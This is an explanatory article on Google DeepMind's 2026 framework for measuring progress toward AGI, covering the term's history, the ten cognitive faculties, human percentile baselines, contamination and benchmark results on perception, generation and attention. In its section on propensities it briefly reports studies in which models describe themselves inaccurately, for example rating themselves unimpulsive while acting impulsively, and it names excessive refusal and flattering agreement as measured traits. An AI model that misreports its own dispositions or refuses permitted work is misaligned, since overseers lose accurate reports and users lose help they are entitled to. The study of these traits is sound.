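# Google DeepMind's cognitive framework for measuring progress toward AGI

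## What the framework is and the problem it addresses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad and strong as a human's. Exact definitions differ, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how close a given system comes. In March 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a proposed method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). The paper divides general intelligence into ten parts, called cognitive faculties, and proposes testing AI systems and ordinary adults on the same tasks in each. Instead of one overall score, a system would get a cognitive profile showing where it falls on the human range in each faculty.

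The paper is dated 16 March 2026 and has thirteen authors, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind when they did the research. The first author is Ryan Burnell, a research scientist, and the last is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Burnell and a co-author, the product manager Oran Kelly, announced the paper on Google's blog on 17 March, and the authors posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May.

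The blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) gives the paper's subtitle as "A Cognitive Taxonomy", while the released PDF has "A Cognitive Framework". In the paper, the taxonomy is only the list of faculties, and the framework is that list together with a testing procedure. The blog post also uses "abilities" where the paper uses "faculties". In the paper, an ability is a narrower category within a faculty. For example, confidence calibration, which means judging how likely one's own answer is to be right, is an ability within metacognition.

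### Where the term AGI comes from

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do jobs that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include organizing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their work does not require.

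Burnell and colleagues quote this definition with the phrase "any phase of operations", but the draft in the online archive of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, has "any phase of industrial or military operations". The omission changes the sense somewhat, because Gubrud was asking whether machines could replace people in production and war, a narrower question than whether they match human cognition as a whole.

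Legg arrived at the same term independently a few years later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking that title too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001, while Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so". Goertzel took the suggestion without much enthusiasm, and said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that "AGI" lacked "a certain pizazz". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards.

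The book applies the term AGI to systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. The two founding definitions therefore call for different tests, and a machine might well pass one and fail the other. To test a machine against Gubrud's definition, one would put it to work in a factory or an army and see whether it could replace the people there. To test it against the book's, one would give it problems its designers had not foreseen.

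Goertzel also has doubts about the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". In his view, no real intelligence is totally general, because every real system has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. If that is right, it is better to ask where a machine is strong and weak than whether it is general. A cognitive profile is an attempt to show those strengths and weaknesses.

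### The difficulty of saying how close AGI is

Burnell and colleagues argue that people now use "AGI" as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI, and that nobody has settled how to measure general intelligence. They say this leads people to both underestimate and overhype current AI tools, makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress, and leaves policymakers without a basis for effective rules. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a series of stages on the way to AGI, called Levels of AGI, but did not settle how to measure how far a system still is from human capabilities. Burnell and colleagues judge that earlier benchmarks, including the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

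Events later in 2026 supported the complaint that claims about AGI are subjective. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On a call with reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, left it to others to decide whether Astra counts as AGI, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Manton Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

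Google DeepMind's leaders were speaking in similar terms that month. The company launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on AGI and its consequences. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the launch under the summary "AGI is close, Google DeepMind says." The introduction on the institute's website, by Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, begins "As we near AGI". That may be true, but "near" is a judgement, and Legg also co-wrote the paper that proposes replacing such judgements with measurement.

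Would a profile have settled the September argument? Probably only part of it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article of 17 September 2026, collected several views that conflict for different reasons:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions on this view, so a low score on the human range would be no objection.
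- Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power on simple queries. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can accomplish and not at how it does so. The amount of training data behind a skill would therefore leave no mark on a profile.
- Goertzel, after using Astra, finds that it does nothing Goertzel could not do alone, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a faculty, because they doubt that anyone can isolate and evaluate it objectively. They do include some of its ingredients, such as cognitive flexibility.

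A profile would bear more directly on Brockman's claim. If Astra scored below the typical adult in learning or social cognition, that would count against the claim for anyone who defines AGI as matching people in every cognitive ability. People who define AGI differently could accept every score and still disagree about the claim.

### The proposal

Burnell and colleagues drew their list of ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own cognitive processes, and the ability to monitor and control them) and executive functions (planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties, which draw on several of the eight. To test a system, evaluators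 first give it a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten results make up the profile.

The choice of a profile rests on the authors' hypothesis that these ten faculties capture the key capabilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They also hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty is likely to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If they are right, averaging the scores is a bad idea because it can hide such a weakness. A system that outperforms 95% of people in nine faculties but only 5% in memory would average 86, and a user couldn't tell from that average that its memory is poor.

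The paper proposes a way to measure AI systems but contains no results for any real one, so it cannot be cited as evidence that a particular system is close to AGI or far from it. Its charts show three hypothetical systems alongside hypothetical human scores. The first system has clear weaknesses, the second scores above the middle of the human sample in every faculty, and the third scores above the best person in the sample in every faculty. The authors do not say which profile would amount to AGI. They do not think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce reliable profiles, and Google opened a public hackathon on Kaggle, its data-science platform, to get some of the missing tests built.

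### The basic ideas of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out the goal, with no instructions in words. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, compared with 99.9% for the same model with an adapter that preserves its reasoning state between requests. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Because the test setup can change the score this much, even a percentage needs a note on how the testers ran the test. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, also cautions against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

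Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. If someone posted a benchmark riddle and its solution online in 2024, a model trained on a 2025 copy of the web may answer it correctly by recall, and no one can tell from the score alone whether the model did any reasoning. Burnell and colleagues worry about strategies as well as solutions. A worked method for the same riddle could spoil the item almost as much as the answer would.

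The usual defence against contamination is a held-out test, whose items the makers keep private. They might write 300 riddles, publish 20 as samples and withhold the other 280. If a system solves 90% of the public riddles but only 55% of equally hard private ones, contamination is the likely explanation. Many of the better existing benchmarks are fully public, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues do not want to build profiles from them.

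Even a clean score means little without something to compare it with. A system that gets 70% of the items right on a test of attention is weak if most adults get 95%, but strong if most get 40%. A human baseline is the set of scores that a sample of people get on the same tasks under the same conditions. ARC Prize has one for ARC-AGI-3, and found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person (the one in the middle of the ranking) on 96% of the levels. Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with the whole range of human scores, from the weakest to the strongest, rather than only with the median person.

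With the full distribution of human scores, evaluators can convert a system's score into a percentile, the percentage of the human sample that scored lower. If 1,000 adults take a memory test and a system outscores 840 of them, it is at the 84th percentile. A percentile can differ widely from the raw score. On an easy test where nearly everyone gets at least 95% right, a system that gets 94% may rank near the bottom, while on a very hard test, 30% might beat nine people in ten. Percentiles also don't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample, since a lead of one point and a lead of fifty give the same percentile. They are therefore better for judging whether a system has reached the human range than how far it has passed it.

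Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, is harder to check than any of these. For example, a test of attention might involve finding every misspelt name in a long document. Software splits text into chunks, often several letters long, before a language model processes it, which makes spelling awkward for the model. A model might therefore miss half the names even if its attention were fine, and evaluators would record a weakness in the wrong faculty. A larger human sample would not help. People see individual letters, so the test may measure their attention well, but the percentile would then compare their attention with the model's ability to spell.

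## How the list of ten faculties was drawn up

Burnell and colleagues started by asking which cognitive processes let humans cope with a complex and changing world. They looked for answers in experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models, and most entries in the paper's appendix cite work of this kind. But the researchers do not describe how they searched the literature or give a rule for choosing among candidates.

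*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) documents more fully how its rival list was drawn up. The team collected candidates from textbooks and handbooks, had ten research assistants search 50 years of literature, and then merged or dropped candidates under stated criteria. They dropped fine motor control, for example, because language models have no meaningful counterpart to it. The final list has 14 domains, including emotion, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning, none of which is a faculty on DeepMind's list. Two of the domains cover language, which DeepMind spreads over perception, generation and learning. Both teams started from human cognitive science, so the choice of faculties evidently still depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

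### What a system does and how it does it

The main rule behind the ten faculties is that they describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how. For this distinction, DeepMind cites David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, and the theory of addition determines what a correct total is. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, the digits might be positions on a metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit. Two registers can both add but differ at the other two levels.

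The faculties belong to the computational level, so Burnell and colleagues do not divide memory into short-term and long-term. That division describes mechanisms of the human brain and may not apply to machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defends a similar rule, arguing that a model which has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. A table of memorized sums would not be competent, because it could not handle a new sum. Evaluators can tell the two apart without looking inside by setting sums that are not in the table, so the rule makes held-out tests more important.

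The framework doesn't follow the rule everywhere. Its entry on reasoning says that automatic pattern matching would typically not count, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answer. It also lists generating internal thoughts as an ability, though it says these may be impossible to evaluate.

### The ten faculties

The list has three layers: faculties, abilities and sub-abilities. For example, social cognition includes social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Learning, however, has six abilities and no sub-abilities, while parts of perception have an extra layer.

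| Faculty | Kind | What it covers | Example from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Basic | Taking in and processing sensory information | Object recognition |
| Generation | Basic | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Tool use |
| Attention | Basic | Focusing cognitive resources on part of a scene, thought or task | Sustained attention |
| Learning | Basic | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
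| Memory | Basic | Storing and retrieving information over time | Memory for specific events |
| Reasoning | Basic | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences | Reasoning by analogy |
| Metacognition | Basic | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognition | Confidence calibration |
| Executive functions | Basic | Directing thought and action toward goals | Planning |
| Problem solving | Composite | Finding effective solutions in particular domains | Intuitive physics |
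| Social cognition | Composite | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Negotiation |

The division into basic and composite faculties is open to question. Burnell and colleagues class executive functions as basic, yet describe them as higher-order abilities that orchestrate thoughts and actions. Fang and colleagues place planning and metacognition in the highest of their three layers, above the simpler capacities that these coordinate. They assign layers according to which abilities develop earlier in people and which support others, and they criticize the DeepMind framework for not using these two criteria together.

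### The central hypothesis

Burnell and colleagues base the profile on the hypothesis that the list leaves out no key capability and that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will likely be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

Suppose a system had a marked, well-measured weakness in attention but could still do everything that most people can do at work and at home. That would be evidence against the claim that every faculty matters. Because the claim includes the word "likely", one such system could be an exception, but several would refute it. A system that matched people in all ten faculties but still failed at ordinary tasks, because it lacked something not on the list, would refute the claim that the list is sufficient.

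Such a test needs a definition of "significant", and the paper does not give a usable one. Elsewhere it says that any system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". That threshold is too high for this purpose, because very few people would meet it in every faculty. If people's ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair of scores correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would be. The great majority of people would therefore have a "significant" weakness somewhere, yet they can do most of what most people can do. The hypothesis is plausible only for much deeper weaknesses.

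The authors accept that the link between faculties and practical performance still needs empirical work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) studied a fairly similar question in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how much each capability matters in their work. The answers converged on a shared core of capabilities. But Prunty and colleagues point out that importance is different from a minimum requirement. In their analogy, an athlete who can jump two metres will clear any bar up to that height and fail above it. The employees reported how important each capability is, but testing the hypothesis would also require knowing the minimum level their work demands.

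### What the authors leave out

Burnell and colleagues left response speed off the list because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They want evaluators to measure it across all the faculties instead. Speed still matters in practice. A self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

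DeepMind's researchers leave touch and smell out of the detailed list because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear, though they acknowledge that both could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing. The omission fits poorly with the hypothesis, which is about real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a robot without a sense of touch might do well on every listed ability and still be unable to peel a boiled egg.

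Creativity is not a separate faculty on the list, partly because it is hard to measure. A common definition requires a creative product to be both novel and of high quality, but judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. The authors also suggest that novelty and quality may be general features of intelligent behaviour. Some of what people call creativity is still covered under problem solving, which includes the ability to generate new scientific hypotheses and experiments.

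The most important omission is propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues mention willingness to take risks and alignment with human values, and call the subject critical for deployment decisions but beyond the paper's scope. Keeping propensities off a percentile scale makes good technical sense, because a stronger tendency is not always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a range of suitable values, so a system can fail by being too cautious or too bold.

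Propensities still affect the scores even though they are not on the list. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone. One of their examples is a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Persuasion is a sub-ability of social cognition in DeepMind's list, so training a system not to manipulate people might lower its score there, and the profile would misrepresent its restraint as a lack of ability.

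Evaluators also can't learn a system's propensities just by asking it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) compared what 25 models reported about themselves with what they did in test scenarios. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most behaved impulsively in the scenarios.

Trials in actual deployment are a way of testing, so they don't belong on a list of abilities. But Burnell and colleagues consider them essential for any system an organization is about to use. A cognitive profile may help explain why a system failed at a job, but they would decide whether to deploy it based on trials of the job itself.

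### Overlaps between the faculties

The ten faculties overlap. Working memory, the ability to manipulate information in the mind while pursuing a goal, comes under executive functions despite its name, because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Mathematics appears twice, with calculation and algebra under reasoning and the application of mathematical techniques under problem solving. Selective attention comes under attention, although according to the appendix psychologists often consider it an executive function. Knowledge of one's own abilities comes under metacognition, but according to the paper it could also be treated as a special case of world knowledge, which is part of memory.

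How an evaluator classifies a task can affect a system's profile. For example, multiplying 47 by 36 without writing anything down could be filed under reasoning, because it is arithmetic, or under executive functions, because the appendix gives intermediate calculation as an example of working memory. A system that failed would get a lower score in whichever faculty the evaluator picked.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the faculties interact and overlap. They cite process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 to explain why people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. A general factor, a single statistical dimension, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores, and the most common interpretation is that it reflects a real general ability. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues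 (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, argue that no such ability exists. In their view, each test item draws on several processes, some specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial material, and others that control attention in any domain. They argue that scores rise and fall together because so many tests draw on the attention-controlling processes, even though no single process is used in every item.

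Their model gives the probability that a person answers an item correctly:

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D} \frac{e^{s_l}}{1+e^{s_l}}, \qquad s_l = \sum_{m=1}^{C} a_l\,(\Theta_{lm} - b_l)$$

Here $D$ is the number of domains the item draws on, and $C$ is the number of processes it draws on within a domain. $\Theta_{lm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_l$ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and $a_l$ is how sharply the item separates stronger people from weaker ones. The terms within a domain are added, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. The probabilities for different domains are multiplied, so strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another. For example, if a puzzle has both spatial and executive demands, and someone has a 90% chance of meeting the first but only a 20% chance of meeting the second, their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%,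 and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 20%.

If real tasks work like this, a severe weakness in one faculty limits what a system can do, however strong its other faculties are, which is roughly the central hypothesis. The theory also implies that the faculties will be hard to measure separately, because tests for many of them would involve the same attention-controlling processes. A single weakness in those processes could then produce several low scores.

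The theory is unsettled even for people. Conway and colleagues say it remains unclear exactly what the attention-controlling processes are. When they reanalysed three earlier datasets, the results did not match their simulation, which they attribute largely to problems in the earlier studies' methods. The theory also concerns differences among people, and a machine's processes need not combine in the same way.

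### Whether human categories fit machines

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine's score on a human test may not measure the human trait, just as a heart rate monitor clamped to a robot arm might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and its scores may lose their meaning outside it. Before comparing two groups, testers should establish measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same true level of a trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. In symbols, $F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$, where $F$ is the distribution of the score $X$, $\xi$ is the trait and $g$ is the group.

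DeepMind's percentiles depend on comparisons of this kind between people and machines. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity as a source of uncertainty but propose no check for invariance. They could fairly answer that they care only about what a system accomplishes, which would justify the comparison on those particular tasks. It would not justify generalizing from the tasks to "attention" or "memory", which the hypothesis about real-world performance depends on.

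Tests designed for humans can fail to measure the intended ability when given to language models. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three established neuropsychological tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Language models keep no record of their own between turns, so the researchers had to supply the history of past moves in two of the tests. This removed the memory component from both, including one meant to test spatial working memory. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles that involve completing a letter sequence by analogy. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. One group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool.

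Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop categories made for machines, but admit that nobody has settled which population of models to calibrate them on. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few originals. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an early attempt outside the cognitive domain, a questionnaire about machine habits such as flattering agreement and excessive refusal. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour on only one trait, verbosity. Self-report is a weaker method than testing performance, but the result suggests that replacing human categories doesn't by itself produce a valid measure.

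Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to measuring AI against humans. They question whether humans are truly general, and would rather AI specialize and surpass people at important tasks than match them at everything. Given that aim, a weakness in one of the ten faculties may not be a defect.

Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. They are certain that AI systems will develop capabilities that do not fit the list neatly, and say that some systems already have them, citing perception by LiDAR (measuring distance with laser light) and the direct generation of images. They have already made one adjustment by including the direct perception of text, which people can take in only through a sense such as sight or touch.

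That answer is good if the list only has gaps, since a later version can add LiDAR under perception. It is weaker if machine abilities divide along different lines, because the faculties themselves would then need redrawing, and the paper does not specify what evidence would justify that. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a template when looking for machine abilities, and revising them as researchers learn how the models work, even if the result is a new set of categories. Human categories are a natural choice for judging whether a machine matches people, because people set the standard, but whether they are also the best for predicting where a machine will fail is an empirical question.

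## Perception, generation and attention

Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, so that a low score shows which is weak. That is hard for perception, generation and attention, because many tasks need all three. To click the right button on a crowded web page, for example, a system has to see the button, ignore the advertisements around it and put the pointer in the right place. If the click misses, the score alone doesn't show which step failed.

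### Perception

Burnell and colleagues define perception as the ability to take in and process sensory information. They divide it into vision, hearing and text, with a separate ability for combining the senses. They think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each one probably helps.

The framework separates low-level from high-level abilities within each sense. Low-level vision picks up surface features such as brightness, colour, edges, depth and motion, while high-level vision includes recognizing objects, counting them and understanding what is happening in a scene. In hearing, judging pitch or loudness is low-level and understanding speech is high-level. In people, one level can fail while the other still works. For example, some patients with brain damage can see an object's shape and colour but cannot recognize it. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy,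 because abilities differ by degree in how much they depend on meaning.

Low-level hearing is fairly easy to isolate. An evaluator can play two versions of the same four-second sound and ask which is louder, which requires no knowledge and almost no reasoning. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,400 two-choice questions about 12 properties of sound. Half are comparisons like this, and half are about a single clip. The differences are large enough for people to hear easily. Three people averaged 91% on a sample of 240 questions. The best of 36 systems, Qwen3-Omni, scored 72%, and about half scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. No system scored above 60% on the direction of a sound or the distance to its source.

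Those systems are now fairly old, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, found a similar weakness in newer ones. They compared 26 audio models with 24 people on tasks covering hearing, memory, reasoning, knowledge and efficiency. Six models beat the people overall, but none beat them on auditory processing. The best model at locating a sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 46%. Only two to five people answered each question, which is enough to show that people are ahead on auditory processing but too few to support percentiles.

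Sun, Chen and colleagues also looked for the source of the failures. An audio model typically has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to answer. They took the encoders from eight systems and trained a small classifier on each one's output. The classifiers got at least 60% right overall, while most of the complete systems stayed near 50%. Most of the encoders had therefore captured information that the rest of the system failed to use. Because DeepMind's framework scores what the whole system accomplishes, it counts this as a problem with hearing, though an engineer might not.

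*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests vision with 2,876 questions that ordinary adults can answer by looking at an image. The researchers generally kept a question only if three adults independently answered it correctly within 60 seconds. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, with 65.6%. Its scores ranged from 92.6% on recognizing grids to 27.5% on counting, so a single score for perception can hide a weakness, much as a single score for intelligence can.

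A model got credit if any one of three attempts was right, which raises the overall figure. The team also removed questions that models already found easy, which lowers it, and did not report how many. The 65.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra misreads ordinary images. Some questions also look hard for people. One asks how many rings match a certain colour, and the answer is 106, so a person would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish in time. A more convincing example shows a speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four models shown read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", which fits the picture better.

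Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test how well AI systems integrate every combination of senses. One way is to check whether adding a sense improves the answers. In *FriendBench* (2026), people and models judged whether two people were friends or strangers. The best models scored 66.7% from sound alone and the same with video added, whereas people did better with the video. The best models matched people on overall accuracy, so comparing total scores would not have shown this difference.

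Another way is to make the senses conflict. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) muted an object in a video and asked models whether it made a sound. The models answered from the picture and did not detect that the sound was missing. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), contradictory sound lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on questions about the picture by about 9%. Contradictory video reduced accuracy on questions about the sound to below 15% for both Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper suggests that poor audio processing may be the cause, since the models were also worse at audio questions when sound and picture matched. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most of the 28 models it tested were weaker on audio than on vision. Evaluators therefore need to test each sense alone before they can attribute a failure to poor integration.

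### Text as a separate sense

Unlike people, a language model takes in text directly, after software splits it into chunks called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of perception, partly because the conversion loses information about things like spelling, just as other kinds of perception lose information. Its low-level abilities are telling symbols apart and dividing a stream of characters into words, and its high-level abilities are understanding language and code.

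*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) sets tasks that depend on individual characters but need little reasoning. In one, a model reads a log of keystrokes and works out the final text. GPT-4 got none right and GPT-5 got all of them. But GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer on the keystroke tasks, while GPT-4 used 22. Hou and colleagues attribute the gains of reasoning models to spelling words out character by character before answering. GPT-5 may therefore have used reasoning to make up for poor perception, and a perception test that records only the final answer would give it the same score either way.

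Reasoning does not remove the problem on every task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), scores ranged from above 99% on one character-level task to below 7% on another, and none of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode could reliably extract the letters between two given positions. Where results clearly differed between random strings and English words, the random strings were usually easier, probably because software splits them into smaller tokens, which leaves more of the letters visible to the model.

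Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person could by reading it. They consider receiving text directly an easier version of reading, because the system does not have to find letters and words in an image. A system could meet this standard and still spell badly, because the standard concerns understanding. Mastering one language is enough to show comprehension. The number of languages a system knows counts as memory, and the ability to pick up new ones counts as learning.

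A model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it receives a question as text or as an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions in both forms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

| Test | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, image | Qwen3-VL-8B, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 |
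| Multiple choice in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 92.3 | 90.9 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| Questions on Wikipedia pages (SQuAD) | 97.5 | 71.7 | 95.0 | 85.5 |
| Questions on scientific papers (QASPER) | 51.9 | 77.3 | 53.3 | 70.8 |

The gap varies in size and direction. Font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it most. Much of the gap has little to do with reading. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 31% to 95% when it first transcribed the maths problems and then solved the transcripts in a separate step. Sun, Yuan and colleagues found that models given images wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the working. An evaluator who used maths problems to test reading would have recorded a weakness in perception for a model that could read the problem but had not worked through it.

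### Generation

Generation is the ability to produce outputs, which Burnell and colleagues divide into text, audio, actions and thoughts. Text generation includes grammar, word choice and code. Speech also needs clear pronunciation, intonation and emotional expression. An evaluator could test control of intonation by asking a system to say "I didn't take your keys" several times, stressing a different word each time. Actions include using tools, controlling a computer with key presses and mouse movements, and motor control of a body or robot.

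Including motor control in generation creates a scoring problem, because most language models have no body. Burnell and colleagues do not specify how to score a system that cannot move. If evaluators gave a chatbot zero on the motor tasks, it would look weak at generation however well it wrote. If they skipped those tasks, its generation score would cover different abilities from a robot's.

Generation covers how well a system produces an output. Deciding which output to produce belongs to reasoning and planning, and the authors think that deciding and producing can be at least partly separated. For example, a chess robot that picks a good move but knocks the piece over has failed at generation, while one that neatly places the piece where it will be captured for nothing has made a bad decision.

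An evaluator can isolate computer control by showing a system a screenshot and naming the exact item to click, so that the system has no decision to make. *PointerBench* (2026) uses this method to test pointing separately from planning. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, a widely used test of this kind. But the test is fairly easy. The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) scored 94.1% on it and only 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software with small controls and dense layouts.

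The scoring rule affects these numbers too. ScreenSpot-v2 counts a click as correct if it lands inside a box drawn around the target. Yuan and colleagues carried out the clicks in live web applications and found that some clicks outside the box had the same result as clicking the target. These tests also don't fully isolate generation, because a tiny button is hard to see as well as hard to hit. In *Seg2Click*, a larger version of the model gained 13.9 points on the smallest targets and 4.6 on the largest, which could equally reflect better vision or better aim.

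An agent can make a good decision and still execute it poorly. *GoClick* (2026) first had general models such as GPT-4o both plan each step and choose where to click, then kept the same models for planning but gave the clicking to a small specialized one. Significantly more steps succeeded with the specialized model, so poor execution had been limiting the general models' performance.

Systems also often fail in the opposite way, getting the facts right but choosing the wrong action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked agents factual questions about a situation and separately had them choose the next action. This failure was the main source of error for every strong system. Under DeepMind's framework, these errors should not lower the generation score. However, the framework does not always separate generation from deciding what to output. It lists word choice under generation, although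 choosing a word is such a decision.

Thought generation means producing internal thoughts, in language, images or a more abstract form, that can guide decisions. Burnell and colleagues accept that thoughts may be impossible to evaluate because they are internal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is an output and may not match the process that leads to the answer.

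Evaluators can at least check whether the written reasoning has any effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers had agents move around small grid worlds described in text. They took the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another and made the agent act immediately. The action followed the inserted reasoning. This is good evidence that the text influences what the agent does, but the experiment does not measure the quality of the reasoning, because an agent could follow bad reasoning just as closely.

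### Attention

Within attention, the ability to focus cognitive resources on part of a scene, a body of information or one's own thoughts, Burnell and colleagues list three main abilities:

- **Attention capacity** is how much a system can focus on at once. A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in, sets only an upper limit, because a model can take in a long document and still overlook most of it.
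- **Selective attention** is focusing on what matters for the current goal. It includes keeping that focus over time, ignoring distractions and shifting focus when necessary.
- **Stimulus-driven attention** is the pull of something new or unexpected, such as a fire alarm during a meeting.

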